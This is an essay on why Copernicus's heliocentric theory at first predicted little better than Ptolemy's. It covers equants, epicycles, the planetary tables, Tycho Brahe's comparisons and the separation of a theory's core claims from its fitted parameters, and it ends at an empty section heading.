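# Why a truer theory can at first look worse than an established one: Copernicus against Ptolemy

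## Two theories of the planets and the question they raise

Nicolaus Copernicus (1473–1543), a church canon and astronomer in northern Poland, argued in *De Revolutionibus Orbium Cœlestium, Libri VI* (1543) that the planets, including the Earth, circle the Sun, and that the Earth does so once a year while turning on its axis once a day. Astronomers then used a theory that Claudius Ptolemy had worked out in Alexandria in the second century, in a treatise later called the *Almagest*. In Ptolemy's theory, the Sun, the Moon and the planets moved round a stationary Earth. Copernicus was right that the Earth moves, but his theory at first gave hardly better predictions than Ptolemy's. The historian of astronomy Gingerich found this in *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* by comparing the old forecasts with modern calculations.

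A truer theory need not fit the observations better from the start. A theory of the planets consists of a few central claims and many numbers, which take a long time to work out. Generations of astronomers had worked them out for a resting Earth, while Copernicus did so largely alone for a moving one. To judge between two such theories before the question is settled, one must separate how much of each theory's success comes from its central claims and how much comes from fitting the numbers. That requires some knowledge of how both theories worked.

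### What the theories had to explain

The stars keep their places relative to one another, so they serve as a fixed background. The Sun drifts eastward against this background along a circle called the ecliptic and returns to its starting point in about 365¼ days. The five planets visible to the naked eye also drift eastward and stay close to the ecliptic. Astronomers give a planet's position by its longitude, measured along the ecliptic, and its latitude, the distance north or south of it.

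The drift is irregular in two ways. A planet moves faster through one part of the sky than through the opposite part, and the fast and slow regions stay fixed among the stars. Astronomers called this the first anomaly. In the second, more striking anomaly, the planet occasionally slows, stops, moves westward for a while (retrograde motion), stops again and resumes its course.

The timing of the reversals is linked to the Sun's position in the sky (Timberlake 2013, *Modeling the History of Astronomy*). Mars, Jupiter and Saturn can appear at any angular distance from the Sun, but the middle of their backward movement always falls at opposition, when they are opposite the Sun. Mercury and Venus never appear more than 28° and 48° from the Sun, respectively, and they reverse around conjunction, when they lie in the same direction as the Sun. All five planets look somewhat brighter while they move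 backward, and Mars brightens the most.

### Ptolemy's model

A model of Mars's motion can begin with one large circle centred on the Earth, called the deferent. A point that travels round it at constant speed in 687 days reproduces only the planet's average eastward drift. If the Earth is moved a little away from the circle's centre, the point still travels at constant speed, but from the Earth it seems to go faster on the near side and slower on the far side. This gives a first anomaly of roughly the right kind.

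Ptolemy explained retrograde motion by having Mars travel round a smaller circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels along the deferent. The line from the epicycle's centre to Mars turns once a year and stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun (strictly, to the "mean Sun", an imaginary Sun that moves at constant speed). At opposition, Mars is therefore on the innermost part of the epicycle. There the epicycle carries it westward faster than the deferent carries it eastward, so Mars appears to move backward. It is also at its brightest then because it is closest to the Earth.

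The last piece is the equant, a point as far from the deferent's centre as the Earth is, but on the opposite side. Ptolemy required the epicycle's centre to move so that an observer at the equant would see it sweep out equal angles in equal times. The epicycle's centre therefore actually moves faster near the Earth and slower far from it. For Mars, the Earth's distance from the deferent's centre is about a tenth of the deferent's radius, according to Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 10* (2025), part of an essay series that derives the ancient model from the modern one.

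Ptolemy found the equant by trial against observations. It works because it approximates the motion that Johannes Kepler described only in the early seventeenth century. Kepler showed that a planet moves on an ellipse, with the Sun off-centre, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. When the orbit is nearly a circle, an off-centre circle with an equant comes very close to this. Richard Fitzpatrick, in the University of Texas' *Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System*, describes Ptolemy's scheme as a version of Kepler's that is accurate to first order in the eccentricity, the measure of how far off-centre an orbit is.

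For Mercury and Venus, the epicycle's centre instead stays on the line from the Earth to the Sun, which is why these planets never appear far from the Sun.

### Copernicus's model

In its simplest form, Copernicus's model has the Earth and the other planets going round the Sun in circles at constant speeds, the inner ones faster. No planet ever reverses direction, but Mars appears to when the Earth overtakes it. For some weeks the line of sight from Earth to Mars swings backward against the stars, much as a slower car seems to slip backward when one passes it. This happens around opposition, when the Earth passes between Mars and the Sun and the two planets are nearest each other. Venus and Mercury move faster than the Earth, so they overtake it.

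This accounts for the second anomaly but not the first, for which Ptolemy used the equant. In his *Commentariolus*, a short sketch of the new theory that was in circulation by 1514, Copernicus granted that Ptolemy's theories were "consistent with the numerical [data]". But he objected that the equant made a body move uniformly about a point other than the centre of its own circle, which broke the rule that heavenly motions are uniform and circular.

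He therefore built the same motion from uniform circles. If *a* is the radius of the planet's large circle and *e* its eccentricity, the circle's centre lies 3/2 *ea* from the Sun. A small epicycle of radius 1/2 *ea* moves along the circle, turning in the same direction and completing two turns for every one of the large circle. (The *Commentariolus* has an earlier version with two small epicycles, one three times the size of the other.) Clayton Gearhart's teaching note *Equants and Minor Epicycles* (College of Saint Benedict and Saint John's University) explains that these small epicycles replace the equant and have nothing to do with retrograde motion, which Ptolemy explained with large epicycles and Copernicus with the Earth's motion.

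How good is the replacement? Let *M* be an angle that grows at a constant rate and *T* the planet's actual angle as seen from the Sun, both counted from the planet's closest approach. To second order in *e*, both the equant and the small epicycle give

*T* = *M* + 2*e* sin *M* + *e*² sin 2*M*.

Kepler's ellipse has 5/4 *e*² in place of *e*² in the last term, so both devices are off from the true angle by at most a quarter of *e*², according to the University of Texas' *Model of Copernicus*. For Mars, *e* is about 1/10, so the term 2*e* sin *M* reaches about 11°, while the error stays under 9 arcminutes (60 arcminutes make a degree). Copernicus discarded the equant's mechanism but kept the motion it produced, and the historian Noel Swerdlow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Nicolaus Copernicus*, calls it "simply false" that he did away with the equant.

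### Why the simplified models agree

Leave the first anomaly aside and let every circle be centred and every speed constant. The two theories then predict exactly the same positions in the sky, and the proof takes one line. To get from the Earth to a planet one can go from the Earth to the Sun and then from the Sun to the planet:

Earth-to-planet = Earth-to-Sun + Sun-to-planet.

Each term is an arrow of fixed length that turns at a constant rate, and the sum of two arrows does not depend on their order. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 2* (2024) derives both of Ptolemy's constructions from this sum. If the Earth-to-Sun arrow comes first, the Sun's annual circle round the Earth is the deferent and the planet's orbit is the epicycle, as in Ptolemy's model of Venus. If the Sun-to-planet arrow comes first, the planet's orbit is the deferent and the annual circle is the epicycle, as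 in his model of Mars. Timberlake matches the circles as follows.

| Circle in Ptolemy's simplified model | Counterpart in Copernicus's |
|---|---|
| The Sun's circle | The Earth's orbit |
| Deferent of Mercury or Venus | The Earth's orbit |
| Epicycle of Mercury or Venus | That planet's orbit |
| Deferent of Mars, Jupiter or Saturn | That planet's orbit |
| Epicycle of Mars, Jupiter or Saturn | The Earth's orbit |

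For Mars at opposition, the two theories give the same distance from the Earth and the same daily backward motion. The *Commentariolus* gives the circle of Mars a radius of 38 and the Earth's a radius of 25, a ratio of 1.52. If the Earth's distance from the Sun is 1, Copernicus places Mars at opposition 1.52 from the Sun, on the same side as the Earth, so the two planets are 0.52 apart. Ptolemy's construction goes out 1.52 along the deferent's radius and back 1 along the epicycle's, which also leaves 0.52. In Copernicus's theory, the Earth moves 0.0172 of these units a day and Mars 0.0139, so the Earth gains 0.0033. At a distance of 0.52, that shifts Mars backward by about 0.36° a day, roughly two-thirds of the width of the full Moon. In Ptolemy's theory, the epicycle carries Mars 0.0172 westward and the deferent carries it 0.0139 eastward, which gives the same 0.36°.

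Ptolemy had no way to notice that the same circle appeared in his models of several planets. Doubling both the deferent and the epicycle of Mars does not change the direction in which Mars appears, so positions in the sky fix only the ratio of the two circles' sizes. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (2015) points out that the Greeks simply called the larger circle the deferent. Because each planet's model had its own scale, the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn came out in different sizes, and nothing showed that they were copies of a single annual motion.

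So observations of direction alone cannot decide between the simplified models. Tycho Brahe's later arrangement, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a resting Earth, also predicts the same directions. The complete models do differ slightly, because each contains different approximations. Ptolemy, for example, let the epicycle of Mars turn at a constant rate, which amounts to ignoring the eccentricity of the Earth's orbit. These differences come from the details of each model's construction, not from whether the Earth moves.

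### From a theory to a prediction

To predict where Mars will be next March, an astronomer needs both the geometry and a set of adjustable parameters taken from observation. For each planet, these are a period, the relative sizes of its circles, the amount and direction of the off-centre shift, and a position on some starting date. Working through the trigonometry for every date would have been very laborious, so astronomers condensed it into tables. A user looked up the planet's average position for the date, then looked up and applied corrections for the two anomalies. Almanac makers used the tables to compile ephemerides, which list the planets' positions day by day.

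In Copernicus's youth the standard planetary tables were the Alfonsine tables, which date from 1273 and are based on Ptolemy's theory. Copernicus owned the printed edition of 1492. Gingerich recomputed all the tables by machine and found that they used Ptolemy's theory in its classical form, with two or three small parameter changes.

The Copernican counterpart took longer to appear. The title page of *De revolutionibus* advertised "most convenient tables", but the University of Cambridge's *Copernicus and Astronomical Tables* describes them as neither exhaustive nor very useful. Erasmus Reinhold, who taught mathematics at Wittenberg, calculated a new set from Copernicus's parameters and published it in 1551 as the Prutenic (Prussian) tables. He included redundant tables so that almanac makers could follow the steps they knew from the Alfonsine ones. Reinhold admired the small epicycles but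 did not accept that the Earth moves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicolaus Copernicus* (2004). He did not need to accept it, because a table of longitudes works equally well whichever body one takes to be at rest.

### The core and the full system

Because so many stages separate the idea from the printed page, an astronomer can't tell from a wrong position in an ephemeris which stage caused the error. Copernicus knew this from experience. In early 1504 he noted that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its position in the Alfonsine tables, but he never gave such errors as a reason for a new astronomy. Gingerich's explanation is that Copernicus knew new parameters in the old system would have corrected them.

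The word "theory" can refer to either a core or a full system. The *core* is the few central claims, without values for the adjustable quantities. Copernicus's core is that the Earth and the planets circle the Sun, while Ptolemy's is that the Earth rests and everything else moves round it. The *full system* adds all the auxiliary assumptions and fitted values needed to compute a position. Copernicus divided his book in much this way. The first of its six parts gives what he called the general structure of the universe, and the other five work out the motions in detail.

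One can often tell that an assumption lies outside the core if it would work equally well in the rival theory. The small epicycle meets this test, since Ibn al-Shatir, an astronomer in fourteenth-century Damascus, used nearly the same device with the Earth at rest. Any accuracy or error it brought to *De revolutionibus* is therefore no evidence about whether the Earth moves.

Comparing one theory's core with another's full system can be unfair. If Copernicus had offered only his core, with plain circles centred on the Sun, Mars would at times have been some 11° from its predicted place as seen from the Sun, and Ptolemy's full system would have been much more accurate. Copernicus instead built a full system on the same core, and the two systems were about equally accurate. What, then, can we conclude from comparing a core that has had little fitting with a full system that has had much?

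Judging a new theory against an established one takes several steps. The first is to compare both theories' predictions with the observations and find out how much of each theory's success comes from adjusting it to fit them. The next is to work out what follows from the new theory's core alone, and weigh that against the closer fit of a rival with more freedom to adjust. After that come considering the evidence against the new theory, looking for a third theory that would do as well, and settling what "more correct" means. The last step is to decide whether to believe the new theory, work on it without yet believing it, or wait, and to keep watching how both theories develop.

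## Comparing the predictions with the observations

### Plain circles on both sides

In the simplest version of Copernicus's model, Mars moves at constant speed in a circle centred on the Sun. This leaves out the first anomaly, which is about 2*e* sin *M* as seen from the Sun. The model is therefore right when Mars is nearest to or farthest from the Sun, and most wrong about halfway between. For Mars, *e* is 0.0934, so the largest error is about 2 × 0.0934 = 0.187 radian, or 10.7°.

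From the Earth the error can look much larger, because Mars at opposition is closer to the Earth than to the Sun. Suppose the model puts Mars exactly at opposition, 1.52 units from the Sun and in line with the Earth at 1 unit, while the real Mars is 10.7° further round its orbit. The real planet is 1.52 × sin 10.7° = 0.28 units to the side of that line and 1.52 × cos 10.7° − 1 = 0.49 units beyond the Earth. From the Earth it appears about 30° from its predicted place, the angle whose tangent is 0.28/0.49. When Mars is on the far side of the Sun, the same error in its orbital position appears as only about 6.5°.

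In *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law*, Lyra (2020) plotted this model against the real positions of Mars and also found errors of up to 30° during retrograde motion. That is the width of a whole zodiac sign, and anyone who knew the constellations would have noticed it without instruments.

Ptolemy's full system was out by at most about 5° for Mars, compared with 30° for plain circles round the Sun. An astronomer with only these two figures would have had good reason to reject the moving Earth. But Ptolemy's system used an off-centre deferent and an equant. Without them, it gives the same directions as plain circles round the Sun, and so the same 30° error. Plain circles fail because the real orbits are off-centre and the planets' speeds vary. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* points out that if the orbits had been centred circles, a plain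 deferent and epicycle would have matched the sky perfectly.

Lyra also calculated that moving the Sun off the centre of Mars's circle, while keeping the speed constant, halves the largest error to 15°, and that adding an equant reduces it to 30 arcminutes. An astronomer could make both corrections whether or not the Earth moved. The equant gives slightly more accurate distances than Copernicus's small epicycle. According to the University of Texas, the equant's greatest error is ½*e*² of the orbit's radius, compared with *e*² for the epicycle. For Mars, these errors are 0.4% and 0.9%.

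Side by side, the largest errors in the longitude of Mars are roughly these:

| | Earth at rest | Earth in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain circles at constant speed | 30° | 30° |
| Full system, as used in the sixteenth century | 5° | 5° |

The two theories do equally well in each row. It is a mistake to compare them across the diagonal, which sets a bare new idea against a finished old system. The 25° difference then comes from the work astronomers have put into the old system, and it would be just as large if they had put that work into the new one instead.

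### How large the errors were

The figures in the bottom row come from Gingerich's *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (1975), which compares the printed ephemerides of the sixteenth century with modern calculations of where the planets were. Johannes Stoeffler used the Alfonsine tables to prepare the leading ephemerides of the years before Copernicus's book. Johannes Stadius was the first to use Copernicus's numbers for a major ephemeris, which began with the year 1554.

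Stoeffler's longitudes for Mars were sometimes wrong by as much as 5°. The Copernican error reached nearly 5° in 1625, as Kepler complained in the preface to his own, much more accurate tables. Gingerich found that each family of tables had its own pattern of errors. Stadius and the other almanac makers who used Copernicus's numbers shared the same pattern. For Mars, the pattern nearly repeated after 15 and 32 years, when the Earth and Mars return to nearly the same places in their orbits. Most of the error was therefore systematic and came from the tables rather than from arithmetic mistakes.

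Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that the state of Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus was a "scandal". Gingerich replied that if Kuhn meant inaccuracy, astronomers' predictions were nearly as inaccurate after Copernicus.

Neither theory had to be this inaccurate. An equant model with well-chosen numbers predicts Mars's position to within 30 arcminutes, so most of a 5° error must have another cause. A single badly fitted number can produce a large error. According to *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model*, Ptolemy's eccentricity for Mars was 0.1000 in modern terms. That is 0.0066 too large, which causes an error of up to 0.76° as seen from the Sun and about 2.2° as seen from the Earth near opposition.

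Placing an orbit's centre correctly mattered far more than getting its shape exactly right. The orbit of Mars is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, and *A Modern Almagest* calls it untrue that circular orbits, which people often blame, were a major source of Ptolemy's error. *Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (Gearhart 1985) concluded that fairly simple extensions of the circle-based models could have matched the best observations made before the telescope. One extension was to measure from the true Sun instead of the mean Sun, and others needed one or two extra epicycles. Ptolemy put the Earth and the equant at equal distances from the deferent's centre, but *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model* shows that distances in the ratio 5 to 3 would have matched the real motion more closely.

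Poor data also limited astronomers. The observations available to Ptolemy and Copernicus were accurate to about 10 arcminutes, according to *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, and some were much worse. Kuhn wrote in *The Copernican Revolution* (1957) that no planetary theory could have reconciled the data Copernicus used.

### Tycho's comparisons

Two sets of tables can have the same worst error but different typical errors. The best evidence on typical errors comes from the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe (1546–1601). Kuhn estimated that Brahe's planetary positions were normally reliable to about 4 arcminutes, so when Brahe found a prediction wrong by a degree, almost all of the error was in the prediction.

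Tycho often recorded both theories' predictions next to his observations. An essay in the review Inference collects every such entry from his notebooks of 1564 to 1601. It labels a prediction "Ptolemy" if it is based on the Alfonsine tables and "Copernicus" if it is based on the Prutenic tables or *De revolutionibus*, then counts how often each came closer to his observations. Tycho sometimes took the predictions from printed ephemerides, but more often calculated them from the tables himself.

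He made the first comparison on 1 May 1564, when he was seventeen, using observed positions in whole degrees. Copernicus's predictions were closer for Mars and Jupiter, and Ptolemy's were closer for Venus and Saturn.

| | Longitude: Copernicus closer | Longitude: Ptolemy closer | Ties | Latitude: Copernicus closer | Latitude: Ptolemy closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 15 | 54 | 4 | – | – | – |
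| Moon | 10 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Mercury | 20 | 11 | 1 | 19 | 11 | 1 |
| Venus | 11 | 19 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 0 |
| Mars | 51 | 7 | 1 | 17 | 38 | 2 |
| Jupiter | 35 | 7 | 1 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| Saturn | 30 | 16 | 0 | 17 | 22 | 0 |
| All | 172 | 122 | 7 | 76 | 118 | 4 |

Copernicus's predictions were more accurate in longitude, mainly because of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and Ptolemy's were more accurate in latitude. For Saturn in late January 1595, Ptolemy's longitude was off by 2°14′ and Copernicus's by 5′, but Ptolemy's latitude was within an arcminute and Copernicus's was off by 50′.

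As early as about 1569, the almanac maker Cyprian von Leowitz told Tycho that Copernicus's predictions were better for the outer planets and solar eclipses, and Ptolemy's for the inner planets and lunar eclipses. The notebooks support this for the outer planets and Venus, but not for Mercury or lunar eclipses. For the lunar eclipse of September 1578, Stadius's Copernican ephemeris put the middle 8 minutes too late, and the Alfonsine tables put it 58 minutes too late. In January 1580 the ephemeris was 32 minutes early and the tables were 62 minutes late, and in August 1581 they were 21 and 34 minutes late.

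### What the counts can bear

The blog post *Copernicus vs. Ptolemy, or, Today's Fact about How Science Evolves* (2014) quotes the physicist Frank Tipler as saying that Tycho compared the two theories with his own observations 294 times and that Copernicus was superior. The number of longitude comparisons, excluding ties, is also 294. When latitudes are included, Copernicus was closer 248 times and Ptolemy 240 times, which is nearly a draw. An almanac maker had good reason to care more about longitude, since conjunctions, oppositions and a planet's place in the zodiac all depend on it. Deciding which theory did better therefore requires first judging which predictions matter.

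The comparisons are also far from independent. A planet moves slowly and the error of a table changes slowly with it, so a second observation a few nights later adds little new information. Of the 51 comparisons in which Copernicus was closer for Mars, 13 fall between 29 April and 28 June 1591. Over those two months the Ptolemaic error rose smoothly from about 2½° to 4⅓° and then began to fall. For Venus, nine of the 19 results in Ptolemy's favour come from April 1589.

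One rough remedy is to count each year once, for whichever theory was closer on most of that year's nights. Copernicus still leads in the longitudes of the outer planets, by 13 years to 2 for Mars, 11 to 4 with one tie for Jupiter, and 11 to 2 for Saturn. Ptolemy leads for the Sun by 6 years to none, with one tie. Counting by year changes the result most for Saturn, because 15 of the 16 nights when Ptolemy was closer fall in a single run from February to April 1600. Even separate years are not fully independent, because the errors for Mars recur after 15 and 32 years and Tycho's notebooks cover only 37 years.

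A count also gives a narrow win the same weight as a wide one. On those 15 nights in 1600, both theories put Saturn between 30 and 46 arcminutes too far along, and Ptolemy was closer by 2 to 5 arcminutes. When Copernicus was closer for Saturn, his median advantage was 2°1′. In August 1593, both sets of tables misplaced Mars by between 4° and just over 5°, with Ptolemy's prediction ahead of the planet and Copernicus's behind it. Most of those nights count for Copernicus, although his predictions were also poor. The only one that counts for Ptolemy is 24 August, and the *Inference* essay suggests that Tycho miscopied the Ptolemaic figure for that night.

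A small observing error could have changed some of the results. Eight of Copernicus's 15 successes with the Sun date from 14 April to 6 May 1583, when one theory put the Sun too far ahead and the other put it too far behind by nearly the same amount. His prediction was closer by 1 or 2 arcminutes each time, and an observing error of little more than one arcminute would have reversed any of the eight. For Saturn in 1600, however, both predictions were on the same side of the planet, so a small observing error could not have changed which was closer.

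The counts may also measure something other than the theories' central claims. The Moon circles the Earth in both theories, so neither its positions nor the times of its eclipses can show whether the Earth moves. The Sun's positions cannot show this either, because its yearly path looks the same in both. Leaving out the Sun and Moon removes 91 of the 301 longitude comparisons. Copernicus then leads by 147 to 60 among the five planets, with three ties, a stronger result than the original total.

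That lead more likely came from newer parameters than from the moving Earth. With plain circles, the two theories make identical predictions for the planets, and the difference between Ptolemy's equant and Copernicus's small epicycle is far too small to explain gaps of 3° or 4°. Gingerich writes in Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments* that changing to a Sun-centred arrangement "does not by itself buy greater accuracy". The Alfonsine tables kept nearly all of Ptolemy's parameters, which were about 1,400 years old by Tycho's time, while Copernicus had adjusted his using recent observations.

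A theory's age affects its accuracy because small errors in a planet's average speed add up. An error of 7 arcseconds a year would have been far too small to notice in a lifetime, but over 1,450 years it comes to 2.8°. That is about the size of the error in the Ptolemaic prediction for Saturn in December 1591, when the Copernican prediction was correct to within 10 arcminutes. An astronomer who thought the Earth stood still could have removed such an error by correcting Saturn's starting position and speed.

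Separating the two causes would require a Ptolemaic system refitted to the observations that Copernicus had. Tycho's notebooks contain no such test, because all his Ptolemaic predictions were based on the Alfonsine tables. His record of the lunar eclipse of November 1584 does give a hint of how much depended on the calculation. He listed four predictions for the middle of the eclipse, all of them late. Of the two based on Copernicus's theory, the one from the Prutenic tables was 2 minutes late and Michael Maestlin's was 1 hour 38 minutes late. The two Ptolemaic predictions were 53 minutes and 1 hour 21 minutes late. The two Copernican predictions therefore differed from each other by more than the Prutenic prediction differed from either Ptolemaic one.

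The *Inference* essay concludes that astronomers had "a good and purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory". Its counts support only the narrower conclusion that someone who needed the longitudes of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn had a good reason to use the Prutenic tables, whatever they thought about the Earth's motion. Tycho, who knew the comparisons better than anyone, never accepted that the Earth moved.

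### Kuhn's two verdicts and Mankiw's parable

Kuhn gave two accounts of how accurate the Copernican predictions were, and the essay in Inference presents them as a change of mind. In 1957 he called Reinhold's tables "measurably superior to the old" for most applications, but called Copernicus's mathematical system "intrinsically no more accurate than Ptolemy's". In 1962 he wrote that for the planets "Ptolemy's predictions were as good as Copernicus'", and that until Kepler the new theory "scarcely improved upon" the old predictions.

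Kuhn's view of the theory itself did not change, but he stopped distinguishing the theory from the tables and no longer praised the tables. His earlier verdict fits the evidence better. Tycho's comparisons show that the tables were more accurate for the longitudes of the outer planets, and the geometry gives no reason to credit the Earth's motion for this. Gingerich's findings are compatible with the earlier verdict. He stressed that the largest errors were about equal, but he also noted that Tycho's comparisons usually came out in favour of Copernicus.

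The stronger claim that Copernicus predicted worse than Ptolemy has circulated outside the history of science. The economist Mankiw (1990) used it in *A Quick Refresher Course in Macroeconomics*. New theories had changed academic macroeconomics over the previous twenty years, but economists in business and government still forecast with the old models. Mankiw compared the two groups with astronomers in Copernicus's day. In his view, academic astronomers should have worked on improving the Copernican system because it promised a simpler and more satisfying understanding, while applied astronomers should have kept to Ptolemy's because it predicted better, and steering a ship by the less accurate system would have been foolhardy.

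Mankiw warned that he was not a historian and could not vouch for the story's accuracy. The story is wrong as a general statement about the planets, since the Copernican tables usually gave better longitudes for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. His navigator would still have had some reason to stay with Ptolemy, because sailors needed the Sun's position to work out their latitude from its height at noon. In March 1586 Tycho found that the Ptolemaic predictions for the Sun were wrong by about 15 arcminutes at most, and the Copernican ones by about 30.

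## Finding out what has been fitted

A straight line can be drawn through any two points, so matching the two points used to fix the line is no evidence for a straight-line theory. A third point on the line does support the theory. The same holds for theories of the planets. Ptolemy used three oppositions of Mars to fix the amount and direction of its off-centre shift and its position on a starting date. His model was bound to agree with those three observations whether or not the Earth moved, so only other observations could test it. Copernicus fixed the same quantities from Ptolemy's three oppositions and three more recent ones.

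Agreement with known data therefore means little until one knows how much of the data went into making the theory. In *On Novel Facts*, Carrier cites the philosopher John Worrall's rule that one may not use the same fact both to build a theory and to support it. The rule is hard to apply if it depends on what a scientist had in mind. Carrier's example is Antoine Lavoisier, the chemist who used oxygen to explain burning. Historians have variously traced his work to the release of air from metal compounds, the weight that metals gain when heated, the disappearance of strongly heated diamonds, and a question about acids. Each account would rule out a different fact as support.

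A stricter version of the rule counts a fact as fitted only if the theory could not have been constructed without it. Carrier objects that this version settles few cases other than those where parameters were adjusted. For planetary tables, however, those are most of the cases we need to settle.

### Why any core can match known facts

A theory's core predicts nothing by itself. *Moving Too Fast* points out that testing Newton's law of gravitation on the Moon also requires the distances of the Sun and Moon and the assumption that light travels in straight lines. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that a failed prediction shows only that something in the whole set of assumptions is false. A defender can therefore keep the core and change another assumption.

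If a theory's core does not itself contradict the facts, its defender can always make the theory imply them by adding the assumption "if the core is true, these facts hold". Nobody would accept this, because anyone could add the same kind of assumption to the opposite core. The practical question is whether respectable auxiliary assumptions, such as Ptolemy's epicycle, off-centre circle and equant, can be just as flexible.

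### How far epicycles can go

Suppose that the Earth is at zero in the plane of complex numbers, and that *n* uniform circular motions carry a planet, each riding on the one before. The planet's position at time *t* is

*z*(*t*) = Σ *a*ₖ exp(*i*ωₖ*t*), with *k* running from 1 to *n*.

Each term is an arrow that turns at a constant rate ωₖ. The length of *a*ₖ is the radius of the circle, and its angle is the arrow's direction at time zero. Each circle therefore has three adjustable numbers.

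If a deferent has radius 1 and its epicycle has radius *r*, and their arrows turn at the same rate in opposite directions, the planet's coordinates are (1 + *r*) cos ω*t* and (1 − *r*) sin ω*t*. With *r* = 0.2, the planet travels round an ellipse 2.4 units long and 1.6 wide. With *r* = 1, it moves back and forth along a straight line.

Hanson gave the general result in *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960). If a motion repeats after a fixed period, never jumps and follows a path of finite length, then for any margin of error, however small, some finite number of circles will keep the planet within that margin of its intended place at all times. This is a standard theorem about Fourier series, which break a repeating motion into simple oscillations. The result also covers motions that never exactly repeat but keep coming as close to repeating as one likes, provided the circles'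 periods don't have to be in whole-number ratios.

Hanson's most striking example is a square orbit. Suppose a planet moves round a square at constant speed, with the corners at distance 1 from the centre. The deferent then needs a radius of 0.81. The epicycles' radii are 1/9, 1/25, 1/49 and so on of the deferent's, and they turn 3, 5, 7 and so on times as fast, alternately against its direction and with it. With the deferent alone, the planet is at most 0.19 from its correct place on the square. One epicycle reduces this maximum error to 0.10, three reduce it to 0.05, and about twenty circles in all reduce it to 0.01.

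A comet that leaves for good does not meet Hanson's conditions, because a set of circles can never carry a body further than the sum of their radii. But astronomers' records are always limited in length. Astronomers can treat any unbroken path in such a record as part of a loop that later closes and repeats, and circles can match that loop. Tilting the circles accounts for latitude. So an astronomer could have fitted any record of planetary positions, however strange, without giving up the stationary Earth.

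Hanson wanted to defend the ancient technique of epicycles against historians who blamed Ptolemy's failure on weak mathematics. The technique works just as well for a true theory. According to *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, Kepler's elliptical motion is also a sum of circular motions, although it takes infinitely many, most of them negligibly small. Success with epicycles therefore doesn't show which body moves.

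But fitting a theory to one quantity can make it less accurate for another. Ptolemy fitted his theory of the Moon to its longitudes, which made the Moon's distance in the theory vary by a factor of almost two. *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* points out that the Moon's apparent size should then vary just as much, and it plainly does not. Copernicus used a second small epicycle instead, which gave equally good longitudes and a much steadier distance.

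### The story of the eighty circles

If astronomers could always add another epicycle, it is natural to suppose that they did. The 1969 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stated that each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. In a more common version of the story, Copernicus replaced about eighty circles with 34.

Gingerich found no extra epicycles in the tables that astronomers used around 1500. The Alfonsine tables give Mars, Jupiter and Saturn one epicycle each. He used them to compute daily positions covering three centuries, and these agreed so closely with Stoeffler's printed ephemerides that Stoeffler must have used the same simple scheme. If a more elaborate and more accurate version had existed, the leading almanac maker would surely have used it. Almost no recorded observations survive from before 1450, so earlier astronomers also had little data to fit extra epicycles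 to. Someone may still have tried adding a few, but those epicycles did not reach the working tables.

The number 34 comes from Copernicus himself, who counted four circles for the Moon, three for the Earth, seven for Mercury and five for each of the other four planets at the end of the *Commentariolus*. The eighty is more doubtful. Gingerich cites the historian Robert Palter, who called the contrast the "80-34 syndrome" and traced it as far back as Arthur Berry's *A Short History of Astronomy* (1898). The larger number seems to come from Girolamo Fracastoro, who described a system of 79 spheres in 1538. But *History of the Planetary Systems* (2022) notes that these spheres were homocentric, meaning that they all shared one centre. Fracastoro's system was a rival to Ptolemy's and had no epicycles.

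Later counts differ because they include different motions:

| Source of the count | What it covers | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gingerich | Longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets | 15 | 18 |
| Gingerich | The same, with the slow turning of the orbits' long axes | – | 22 |
| *Commentariolus* | The whole system, as Copernicus counted it | – | 34 |
| Ernst Zinner, a historian | The same, with motions Copernicus left out | – | 38 |
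| *Quasi periodic motions* | Basic uniform motions in the whole system | 43 | 34, later more |

Gingerich's counts, 15 circles for Ptolemy and 18 for Copernicus, are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, and by them Copernicus's system is slightly more complicated. But the totals depend on counting conventions. An equant can be counted as no circle at all, or as infinitely many, because reproducing its motion exactly takes infinitely many uniform circles.

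Counting devices is a mistake because it ignores how much freedom each device had. The equant of Mars, Copernicus's small epicycle and the two small epicycles of the *Commentariolus* use different numbers of circles to do the same job, but each construction has the same two values to fit, one size and one direction. Copernicus's small epicycle adds nothing to fit, because its radius is always a third of the main circle's off-centre shift and its rate depends on the planet's. The second epicycle in the *Commentariolus* adds nothing either, because one is always three times as large as the other.

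The square orbit is a more extreme example. It takes infinitely many circles, but a rule fixes all their relative sizes and speeds, leaving only the square's size and orientation and the planet's period and starting point to choose. Twenty circles without such a rule would have sixty adjustable numbers.

### The Sun in every planet's model

The most arbitrary part of Ptolemy's system was its link to the Sun. In each planet's model, the motion of either the epicycle or the deferent exactly matched the Sun's yearly motion, although a stationary Earth did not require this. The same construction would have allowed Mars an epicycle that turned once in 400 days, or one whose radius pointed in a different direction from Jupiter's.

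Ptolemy had to take a rate and a starting direction from observation for each of the five planets, and all five pairs matched the Sun's. Whether we count these as ten fitted numbers or as one rule applied five times, the core of his theory gave no reason for the match.

*Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model* suggests that these coincidences led Copernicus to his theory. Putting the Sun at the centre and scaling the orbits suitably removes the coincidences, as Physics Today's *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model* explains.

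### How much accuracy was still to be had

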